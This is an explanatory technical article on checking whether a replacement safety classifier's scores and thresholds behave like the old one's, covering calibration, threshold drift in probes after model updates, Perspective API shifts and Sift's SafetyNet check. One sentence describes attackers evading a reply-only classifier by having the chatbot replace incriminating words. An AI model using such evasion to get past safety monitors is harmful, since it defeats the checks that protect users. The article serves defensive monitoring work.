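# Comparing a new safety classifier's confidence scores with the old one's before deployment

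## What do a safety classifier's scores and threshold mean?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a piece of content is to break a written policy on harmful material. Companies that run AI chatbots use classifiers to catch content such as a request for weapons instructions or a reply that encourages self-harm. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* compares a classifier to the labeller behind an email spam filter. The classifier gives each piece of content a confidence score, usually from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the content is more likely to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags any content that scores at or above it.

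The classifier now in service is the incumbent, and the new one proposed to replace it is the candidate. A candidate can be better at telling harmful content from benign and still perform badly when first deployed, because a score of 0.80 from the candidate may not mean the same as 0.80 from the incumbent. Comparing the two models' scores before the switch can catch this problem.

### Where a classifier sits

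A classifier can score the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, or the reply before the user sees it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treated these as two separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and the chatbot mostly supplies it. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt while the chatbot is still writing. Attackers had been getting past a classifier that scored only the reply, by having the chatbot replace incriminating words with innocent ones.

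Systems also differ in what they do after a flag. Some refuse the request. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a lightweight first classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% to a second one that needed more computing, and a first-stage flag alone never led to a refusal. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used two thresholds at Google DeepMind. The lightweight classifier settled the cases above the upper threshold and below the lower one, and a language model judged those in between. People may also review flagged content. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a mix of automated systems and human review, and OpenAI, in its moderation guide for developers, suggests using the scores to fill human-review queues and advises against treating them as automatic blocking decisions. Because a wrong flag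 means refusing a customer in one system and only a little extra computing in another, a sensible threshold for the first would be needlessly high for the second.

### Where the score comes from

The oldest common design is a text classifier trained directly on labelled examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's classifier. A neural network turns the text into a list of numbers, and an output layer converts the list into scores for eight categories, including hate, violence and self-harm. An operator who wants a single number per input can take the highest category score, as Inan and colleagues did when they compared services like OpenAI's with their own model.

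That model, Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model fine-tuned to give a verdict. Its input holds a list of forbidden categories and the conversation to judge, and its first output word is "safe" or "unsafe". The score comes from the probability behind that word. A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every word it might produce next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep only the logits of the two verdict words, z(unsafe) and z(safe), and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to 1:

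score = exp(z(unsafe)) / [exp(z(unsafe)) + exp(z(safe))]

A probe does without a second large model. While a chatbot processes a prompt it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, its hidden states, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those. The simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe multiplies the hidden state x of each token (a word or part of a word) by a list of learned weights w, averages the results over the prompt and adds a constant b:

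score = σ(average of w·x over all tokens + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Probes need very little extra computation, because the chatbot has to compute its hidden states anyway, and Google has deployed probes in Gemini based on this work. Their particular weakness is that they depend on the chatbot's underlying model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines what happens when a developer updates that model but leaves the probe and its threshold unchanged. The probe then works on hidden states that it was not trained on, so the operator has in effect installed a new classifier without choosing to.

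A score can be thought of as a logit z, which can take any value, that a sigmoid converts to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.80 corresponds to a logit of about 1.39. Llama Guard's formula is the same sigmoid, with z equal to z(unsafe) minus z(safe).

### What happens at the threshold

Suppose an incumbent scores 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the operator has set the threshold at 0.80.

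| | Harmful | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.80 or higher (flagged) | 800 | 990 | 1,790 |
| Score below 0.80 | 200 | 98,010 | 98,210 |
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of inputs that are harmful, here 1%. The flag rate is the share of all inputs that score at or above the threshold, here 1.79%. The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 990 of 99,000, or 1%. These two rates together make up the operating point. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here 800 of 1,790, or 44.7%. More than half of the inputs the old classifier flags are therefore benign, even though it flags only 1% of benign inputs.

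The quantities are tied together:

flag rate = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Precision is the first term divided by the flag rate, so it depends heavily on how rare harm is. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. At that prevalence, a classifier that still flags 80% of harmful prompts and 1% of benign ones would flag 32 harmful prompts and about 1,000 benign ones in every 100,000, for a precision of 3%. If precision falls after a change of model, an operator cannot attribute the drop to the model without knowing whether the traffic also changed.

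### Ranking, calibration and operating point

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier ranks harmful inputs above benign ones, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Medical statisticians call it the C-statistic and define it by counting pairs, as *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* does. In the running example there are 99 million pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, and AUROC is the share of them in which the harmful prompt has the higher score.

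A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the inputs are harmful. For example, 70% of the inputs it scores at 0.7 should be harmful. The old classifier is not calibrated on this traffic. It flags only prompts that score at least 0.80, so at least 80% of them would be harmful if it were calibrated, but only 44.7% are. Real guard models tend to be overconfident in the same way. Liu and colleagues tested nine and found that several, including Llama Guard, made most of their predictions with a confidence between 90% and 100%, well above their actual accuracy. An operator can still use the 0.80 threshold as long as the two error rates at that threshold are acceptable.

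Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to every one of the incumbent's logits changes its calibration and operating point but not its AUROC. The addition doubles the odds behind every score, so 0.80 (four to one) becomes 0.889 (eight to one), and 0.667 becomes 0.80. AUROC stays the same because the prompts keep the same order. Calibration gets worse because the 1,790 prompts that the incumbent flagged now all score 0.889 or higher, but still only 44.7% of them are harmful. The operating point moves because, at a threshold of 0.80, the classifier now also flags prompts that used to score between 0.667 and 0.80. If that band holds 40 harmful and 600 benign prompts, the true-positive rate rises from 80% to 84%, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.6%, and precision drops from 44.7% to 34.6%.

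Threshold drift is such a change in the operating point while the threshold number stays the same. Shire and Kim note that a model update that moves every score by an equal amount doesn't change AUROC but can still move benign prompts across the threshold. *Risk prediction models for incident type 2 diabetes in Chinese people* adjusts the constant term of logistic models to correct them for a new population, and doesn't measure ranking again because the adjustment cannot affect it. Ranking can also change when decisions don't. For example, shuffling the scores of all the prompts below 0.80 among themselves would almost certainly lower AUROC without changing any flags.

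Published guard models can rank replies about equally well and still perform very differently at the same threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them at a threshold of 0.5. It measured ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, as AUROC does. It measured performance at 0.5 by F1, which combines precision and recall. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma ranked slightly better than the 9-billion-parameter version, with an AUPRC of 90.9 against 88.4, but its F1 was only 26.2 against 62.7. The likely reason is that the smaller model scores most harmful replies below 0.5, since it also flagged only 2.5% of a separate set of harmless prompts with alarming wording. Its low F1 is therefore mostly due to the threshold. Swapping one version for the other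 based on AUPRC, and leaving the threshold at 0.5, would produce a very different filter.

Changing the threshold has little effect when nearly all of a classifier's scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would change almost none of its verdicts. When the researchers held false positives to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. They tested only one reasoning guard, as a competitor to their own model, so the figure may not apply to others. Still, it shows that two models with respectable accuracy can give an operator very different options for trading off recall against false positives.

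### Why a threshold belongs to one model

Operators often choose a threshold to meet an error rate they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set one so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. For the first stage of their cascade, which uses little compute, they instead aimed to limit missed attacks, and chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks. The operator in Shire and Kim's study wants to flag 1% of benign prompts, so it scores a set of benign prompts, sorts them by score, and puts the threshold where the top 1% begins. For the incumbent in the running example, that point is 0.80. This value depends on how the incumbent's scores are distributed over that set of prompts, so for another model the top 1% might begin at 0.55 or 0.97.

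*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six candidate models for a gate that decides when a software assistant should offer a hint, which is not a safety task. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied by more than a factor of three across the models, and in the worst case a model lost 28 points of F1 when it ran at another model's operating point. The models' headline scores did not predict how much false alarms would change, or even whether they would rise or fall. Six different models probably differ more than two successive versions of one model do, so these figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of its usual size.

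OpenAI has long told developers much the same about its moderation service. Its current guide says that the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so "custom policies that rely on category_scores may need recalibration over time." The warning remains even though OpenAI promised in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that scores would be more consistent across future models. It applies to developers who set their own cutoffs on the category scores. Those who use the service's ready-made flag leave the cutoffs to OpenAI, and these do not seem to be 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer shows an image that the service flagged although its highest score was 0.35.

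A developer can put off the problem by pinning a version. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page offers a dated snapshot, which stays fixed, and a "latest" label, which can move to a new model while the developer's cutoffs stay the same. Figures published for a new version will be of limited help if they resemble the current ones. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no error rates at any threshold. *Calibration*, a paper on predictive models in health care, reports that systematic reviews have found a similar pattern in that field, where researchers check calibration far less often than ranking.

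An operator can test a candidate before deployment by running it in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic while the incumbent still makes all the decisions. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way and learned that it would flag 0.05% of production traffic. In the running example, the candidate flags 2,090 of the 100,000 prompts at the old threshold of 0.80, which is 300 more than the incumbent. The extra flags might be attacks that the incumbent missed or harmless prompts from ordinary users, and the operator can't tell which from the total.

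## How far do scores move when a classifier is updated?

How far the scores move depends mostly on what the developer changed. When Shire and Kim ran the same language model on a newer type of graphics card, the false-positive rate of their probes stayed within 0.3% of its old value. When they replaced that model with its instruction-following release, the rate rose about fifteenfold. Most measurements of this kind come from probes on openly released language models, with further evidence from fraud detection and from Perspective API, a hosted service that scores comments for toxicity.

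### What makes the scores shift

Retraining on new data is one common cause of score changes. A classifier trained on new attacks will score similar prompts higher, and other prompts' scores will move too because the classifier uses the same weights for all of them. Feedzai, a company that scores payments for fraud, has to deal with these changes at every update because its clients set their own thresholds. *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a threshold of 0.9 catches the riskiest 1% of transactions with one version and 5%, or 0.1%, with the next. Feedzai released one new version ten weeks sooner because its clients did not have to adjust their thresholds.

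A developer may also change the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise. Suppose a mistake on a harmful example now costs k times as much as the same mistake on a benign one. For a group of similar inputs of which a fraction q is harmful, the average penalty for giving them all the score s is −kq·log(s) − (1 − q)·log(1 − s). The score that minimises it satisfies

s / (1 − s) = k × q / (1 − q)

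The odds behind every score are therefore k times the true odds. With k = 2 they double, which raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.6% in the running example. Another common change is to train towards softened targets, such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, to make a model less overconfident. A model that fitted those targets perfectly would never score above 0.95, so a threshold of 0.97 would flag nothing. Real models fit their targets only approximately, but their scores shift in the same direction.

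If the developer changes the policy, some scores should change. A prompt that was benign under the old rules may be harmful under the new ones, so a higher score would be correct. Adding a category can also raise an input's highest category score, but not lower it, when the scores in the old categories stay the same. This affects operators who use the highest score. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard out of their main comparison because Meta had changed the list of hazards between releases, which would have mixed the effect of new rules with that of a new model.

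A probe's scores also shift when the developer replaces the language model it runs on, and the replacement may change the prompt format as well as the weights. Llama 3.1, for example, adds default system text before the user's prompt, so the probe scores a different input even when the user types the same words.

### Training on fewer benign examples

Fraud is rare, as harmful prompts are, and developers often leave most of the benign examples out of the training data so that the model can learn more from the harmful ones. This is called undersampling. Let β be the share of benign examples that the developer keeps. Leaving out the rest multiplies the odds of harm in the training data by 1/β, and the model learns those inflated odds. To recover the real odds, the developer multiplies by β again:

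p / (1 − p) = β × s / (1 − s)

Here s is the raw score and p the corrected one. Solving for p gives the formula that Correia and colleagues use:

p = βs / (1 − (1 − β)s)

With β = 0.02, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.01 / 0.51, so an input that looks as likely as not to be harmful has only about a 2% chance of being so. Feedzai's own models differ in how much they undersample. Two of the three in one system kept about 18% of the legitimate transactions, and the third kept about 2%. The formula gives very different meanings to the same raw score from the two kinds of model:

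| Raw score | Corrected score, 18% kept | Corrected score, 2% kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 66% |

If a developer retrained a model on 2% of the benign examples instead of 18% and changed nothing else, the operator would have to raise a threshold of 0.80 to 0.973 to flag the same inputs. AUROC would not change, because the retraining adds the same amount to every logit.

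Correia and colleagues found that the correction reduced the expected calibration error on Feedzai's data. This error is the average gap between a model's scores and how often fraud occurred at those scores. It fell by 82% to 98% on validation data, depending on the model, and by 91% for the combined system on live client data, from 0.0425 to 0.0039. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for fraud and 0 otherwise), also fell by 91% on live data, but one model's Brier score improved by only 34% on validation data.

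The live result is the more surprising one because the formula assumes that live traffic resembles the training data apart from the missing examples, and here it did not. The researchers' explanation is that undersampling as heavy as 2% distorts scores more than anything else does. A safety team may see smaller gains. The formula also assumes that the developer removed benign examples at random. A team that wants to reduce false alarms has reason to keep the difficult ones, such as a chemistry student's question about explosives, and then no single value of β fits every prompt.

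Correcting the scores is itself an update that can make an existing threshold unsuitable. With β = 0.02, a raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.07, so an operator who adds the correction and leaves the threshold at 0.80 will flag almost nothing. On one new client's traffic, every score from an eight-model system at Feedzai fell below 0.1 until a final step spread them over the whole range.

In another Feedzai case, a better model would have raised fewer alerts at a client's old thresholds, leaving the client less protected. Feedzai added a third model to a system of two, and the share of fraud caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 1.1 percentage points. Correia and colleagues calculated how scores on one client's traffic would have been distributed if Feedzai had not also refitted the final step. About 35% more transactions than intended would have scored below 0.1, and every higher band would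 have held fewer than intended. A caption in the paper calls this over-alerting, but the main text correctly describes it as a reduction in alerts.

### A frozen probe on an updated language model

Shire and Kim provide the most detailed measurements of threshold drift in safety classifiers. They trained each probe on an old language model and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then measured the false positive and false negative rates before and after replacing that model. They tested 16 updates between public models of at most 9 billion parameters, and repeated two of them on a second dataset, making 18 cases.

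With 1,000 benign prompts, only about ten score above a 1% threshold, so a different sample could move it noticeably. The researchers therefore randomly split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one part to set the threshold and another to test it, then averaged the results. They counted a case as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled ("failing closed") or fell by at least half ("failing open").

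Eleven of the 18 cases met this definition: ten failed closed and one failed open. The table gives eight of the 18.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
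| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 0.732 → 0.741 | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 0.828 → 0.814 | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, at the top of the table, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table shows a ratio of 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 random divisions.) At those rates, the 99,000 benign prompts in the running example would produce about 15,000 wrong flags instead of 1,000. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases.

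The true-positive rate rose in all ten cases that failed closed because the same threshold had become stricter. The probes had not become worse at recognising harm. In the bottom row, the threshold became much more lenient, so the number of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 738 to 365 per 1,000, while its false alarms almost disappeared. An operator watching only the flag rate or the number of user complaints might mistake this for an improvement.

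The counts give limited support for a general rule. Four of the ten cases that failed closed are borderline, because their range of ratios across the random divisions included 2. The counts also depend on the target rate. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts instead of 1%, five cases failed closed and one failed open. The cases with larger shifts still failed closed, while the five that no longer did had moderate ratios at the 1% target, between 2.1 and 3.2, and fell just below the cutoff of 2 at the 5% target.

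An average over benign prompts can also hide a shift in scores for one kind of prompt. The researchers scored XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged ordinary benign prompts 1.2 times as often as before, which does not count as damage. It flagged the XSTest prompts 2.2 times as often.

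### Whether the kind of update matters

Shire and Kim ran their tests in two phases. In the first, eight of nine cases failed closed. In the second, two of nine failed closed and one failed open. The kind of update may explain the difference. Every first-phase update started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and most replaced it with an instruction-following version. The second phase mostly compared instruction-following models with their successors.

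The two phases differed in other ways too, so this explanation may be wrong. In the first phase, the probe read the bare prompt. In the second, the instruction-following models received each prompt in their usual chat format, and the probe read only the user's part. The researchers also used different data in each phase, and only in the second did they select updates by a rule fixed in advance. When they repeated the second phase with a probe that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, three of the nine updates changed category, and two of those now failed open. They also chose the probe's layer afresh for that repeat, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reading position.

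Some outside evidence supports the idea that updates to base models are riskier. Shire and Kim cite *The base case*, an anonymous 2026 submission that followed probes with a 5% target through the training stages of two models. It found that the threshold's false-positive rate moved less after updates to models that had already been through the later stages than after updates to base models. An operator who replaces one instruction-following release with the next may therefore expect a smaller shift on average, but the one update that halved the true-positive rate was also a change from one such release to the next.

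In a more controlled experiment, Shire and Kim changed only the training text. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, to fine-tune one Mistral model on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and separately on two sets meant to make a chatbot safer. The safety sets pushed the false-positive rate much further from its target. Averaged over the model's layers and measured on a logarithmic scale, the error was between 5.4 and 7 times as large as with Alpaca. After only 25 training steps on one of the safety sets, PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for Alpaca. Longer training did not increase the error.

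The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They trained each version only once. The second safety set also contained some of their test prompts, so the comparison between PKU-SafeRLHF and Alpaca is more reliable. If that result holds, safety training a chatbot is more likely to disrupt the probe that monitors it than training it on general instructions.

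### The mean and spread of benign scores

Most of this damage follows from two simple changes: the benign scores move up or down as a group, and they spread out or bunch together. Shire and Kim describe this with what they call a two-moment model. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The model gives each benign prompt a predicted new score:

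predicted score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of these scores at or above the old threshold.

Small changes in the scores can greatly increase the false-positive rate because the threshold sits far out in the tail of the benign scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the mean by half a standard deviation increases the rate to 3.4%. Increasing the standard deviation by 30% without moving the mean increases it to 3.7%, and both changes together increase it to 8%. If the harmful scores shift and stretch in the same way, AUROC does not change.

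Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the second phase before they had any of its test scores. The nine updates, across several layers of each model, gave 63 cases, and the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of them. Many of those cases were easy to predict because they hardly changed. Among the 22 that changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the predictions were that close in 77%. A simpler version of the prediction method, which used the change in the mean and ignored the spread, was that close in only 41%. The first phase gave a similar contrast, 86% against 27%, although the researchers had not fixed those predictions in advance. Subtracting a constant from the candidate's scores would therefore often leave much of the shift in place.

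The model can explain a shift only after the fact, because it needs the mean and spread of the new scores. It was also less accurate when the researchers moved all the scores up or down by a fixed amount. In those tests it came within a factor of 1.5 in 66% of cases, and every miss followed a downward move. The misses probably occurred because a downward move leaves so few benign prompts above the threshold that a handful of them determine the rate.

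### Updates judged by AUROC

In an earlier study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested which model updates make a probe worse at ranking. Duan trained probes for four tasks on two language models, using six layers and five versions of each probe, and scored them again after twelve kinds of update. Some combinations were unavailable, which left 2,520 results. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

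Fine-tuning caused big drops far more often than quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Quantisation caused them in 1.9% of cases, LoRA fine-tuning in 43%, and QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model that is already quantised, in 54%. After each type of fine-tuning, about 14% of the probes had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan regards as unusable. No probe fell that low after quantisation.

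The frequency of big drops also varied by task. Probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of cases, those for harmful prompts in 36%, and those that separate unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes in 8%. An operator with a separate classifier for each category of harm can therefore find that one still works after a single update and another doesn't.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shire and Kim, who found large changes in false positives and almost none in AUROC. None of their 18 cases would count as stale under Duan's criteria. The two studies used different probes. Duan read the hidden state of the last token only and reported on all six layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens and used the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, they saw AUROC fall by up to 0.11. Shire and Kim's LoRA runs still harmed ranking less than Duan's, with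 a median fall of about 0.009 against 0.037, a difference they say they cannot explain.

Duan's reassuring result for quantisation covers ranking only. The study also recorded the share of harmful inputs caught at a 1% false-positive rate, but not the false-positive rate that an unchanged threshold would produce after the update. A quantised model could therefore keep its AUROC and still need a new threshold. *Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, a 2026 submission cited by Shire and Kim, reports that a probe's flag rate at a fixed threshold fell after another form of compression, which removed half of a model's weights in a regular pattern.

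Even when AUROC falls, the drop can understate how much detection worsens at a strict threshold. For Duan's harmful-prompt probes, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. AUROC covers the whole range of thresholds, while most safety classifiers operate at one end of it.

### Perspective API, 2020 to 2026

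Users of a hosted classifier may not know that it has been updated. Perspective API, run by Google's Jigsaw unit, was for years the standard tool for measuring toxicity in text, and researchers used its scores to label training data, filter text and grade finished language models. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues measured how much those scores had changed by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. This collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web already had Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier. Its creators had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range.

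| Toxicity score | Sentences, original scores | Sentences, 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A website that removed comments scoring 0.75 or higher would have removed about a fifth as many of these sentences in 2023 as in 2020. The collection also splits each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. The number of prompts that scored above 0.5 fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, although the paper's text gives 49%. The mean prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

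The same service's other scores moved by different amounts. The researchers measured how far, on average, scores would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.097 for toxicity, 0.189 for threats and 0.046 for flirtation. For toxicity, the distance almost equals the fall in the mean, so almost all of the movement must have been downward. A developer who checked only the toxicity score would have missed a shift in the threat score that was nearly twice as large.

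The table probably overstates the shift on ordinary text. A quarter of the sentences were collected only because the old version had scored them above 0.75, and few sentences on the web score that high. Any second classifier that disagreed with the first at random would give many of them lower scores. But Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text that had not been selected this way, and some of those scores fell considerably too. One example was text from UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic that had been published only a few months earlier. Its developers had generated 25 continuations of each prompt, and the highest toxicity score for each prompt averaged 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text, the average was 23.6%.

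The researchers found no announcement explaining such a large change. Perspective's maintainers had told users that they could not announce every update and that scores might change without warning. The study does not show that the newer scores were worse. Jigsaw retrained the service partly to correct its biases, and without human labels the researchers could not tell whether a changed score corrected a bias or missed an insult.

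The shift also changed comparisons between other systems. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, stored Perspective scores for the text that each model produced. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text in April 2023, only about six months after HELM launched, the share of toxic text changed for 13 of the 37 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places because other models' figures improved while its own stayed the same.

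According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Websites that still use Perspective will have to switch to a different developer's classifier, and there is no reason to expect its scores to match Perspective's at any threshold. To compare the two, they need to score a sample of their own content with Perspective before it shuts down.

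## How are the old and new score distributions compared?

A score affects an operator's decision only through whether it reaches the threshold, so it is most useful to compare the share of inputs that each classifier scores at or above the threshold. In the running example, that share is 1.79% for the incumbent and 2.09% for the candidate. The developer of a hosted classifier often doesn't know its customers' thresholds, so it has to compare the shares at every threshold.

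For any threshold t, let p_old(t) be the share of inputs that the old classifier scores at t or higher, and let p_new(t) be the same share for the new one. Plotted against t, each share forms a curve that falls from 100% at a threshold of 0 towards zero at a threshold of 1. This curve is called the reverse cumulative distribution, and an operator can read the flag rate at any threshold from it.

### SafetyNet's relative change

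Sift, which scores online events, such as orders, for fraud, built a pre-release check called SafetyNet on these curves. It needed this check because its customers block events or send them to reviewers at fixed scores (Dadok, 2018, *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*). A sudden rise in the share of events above one of those scores could block good users or overwhelm the reviewers, and a sudden fall would let more events through without review.

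SafetyNet measures the relative change in the share:

θ(t) = (p_new(t) − p_old(t)) / p_old(t)

Dadok uses two review queues to show why to divide by the old share. One grows from 20% to 21% of traffic, and the other from 0.5% to 1.5%. Both grow by one percentage point, but the first queue's workload rises by 5% while the second's triples. Shares as small as the second queue's are realistic in fraud detection. Sift describes an example customer that blocks 0.5% of its orders in the United States and 0.7% in Germany. In the running example, θ at 0.80 is 300/1,790, or 16.8%.

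To run the check, Sift sends separate parts of its traffic to the two models and collects a sample of scores from each. At every whole-number score on its 0-to-100 scale, it counts the events above that score and calculates θ. If it knows which thresholds a customer uses, it can focus on those.

Sift then puts a confidence interval around each θ, because a finite sample will show some difference even between identical models. With large samples, it treats 1 + θ as the ratio of two rates and assumes that the logarithm of this ratio follows a bell curve. If x_old of n_old events score above the threshold with the old model, and x_new of n_new with the new one, the usual standard error of the logarithm is

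SE = √(1/x_old − 1/n_old + 1/x_new − 1/n_new)

When samples are small, Sift instead adds a small constant to the counts and estimates the interval by bootstrapping (resampling the data many times).

In the last step, SafetyNet compares each interval with a band of acceptable changes around zero and marks a threshold only if the whole interval lies outside the band. Each customer gets a list of thresholds at which the new model would noticeably change the volume of events. For customers who care more about letting trustworthy users through quickly, Sift can run the same analysis on the share below each score.

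If the two flag counts in the running example came from separate samples of 100,000 prompts, the standard error of the log ratio would be 0.032, and the 95% interval for θ would run from 9.7% to 24.3%. The log ratio is about 4.9 standard errors from zero, so the flag rate has almost certainly risen. But an operator who tolerates changes of up to 10% would get no alarm, because the lower end of the interval is just below 10%.

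The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the flag rate is stable. With 1,000 scores from each model, a jump from 10 flags to 20 gives an interval of −6% to +325% for the change in flag rate. That interval overlaps any band around zero, so SafetyNet's rule wouldn't raise an alarm even though the number of flags doubled. To show that a change is acceptably small, an operator needs an interval that lies entirely inside the band, which takes a larger sample.

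Testing 101 thresholds also creates more chances for a false alarm. The band reduces this problem because a chance difference has to fall outside the band, not just differ from zero. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their events, so one unlucky sample will tend to cause false alarms at several thresholds in a row.

Sift runs the analysis separately for each customer, which matters because changes can cancel out in a total. Suppose two customers have the same size and flag rate. If one's flag rate rises by 40% and the other's falls by 40%, the combined rate stays the same. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in credit scoring, where one trait of a bank's customers can push their predicted risk up while another pushes it down. An analyst who looks only at the average would then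 wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

In early 2019, Sift's engineers realised that a release could pass the company's automated tests and still raise a customer's block or acceptance rate, according to *Watchtower* (Gurnov, 2020), which doesn't explain how this happened. Sift responded with a system that learns each customer's normal decision rates and alerts staff to unusual changes. In its first month, the system helped Sift find a badly calibrated model for one customer before releasing it.

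### Why histograms mislead

Comparing histograms of the two sets of scores hides changes in the part of the range where operators put their thresholds. Dadok warns that long-tailed distributions are hard to compare by eye. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 prompts in the running example score below 0.1. On a histogram whose tallest bar is 10 centimetres high, the candidate's 300 extra flags would add a total of a third of a millimetre, spread over the bars above 0.80.

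Sift's engineers preferred two other graphs. One shows the reverse cumulative curve for each model. The other shows θ and its confidence interval at every score, with a line for the largest acceptable change and red marks at the scores where the new model would be disruptive. On the second graph, the same 300 flags appear as a 16.8% rise.

### Single-number measures of distance

Monitoring software often reduces the difference between two distributions to a single number. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

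D = maximum over all t of |p_new(t) − p_old(t)|

The population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in credit scoring, divides the scores into groups and compares the share of inputs in each:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves:

W = ∫ |p_new(t) − p_old(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

This is the average movement in scores that Pozzobon and colleagues reported for Perspective API.

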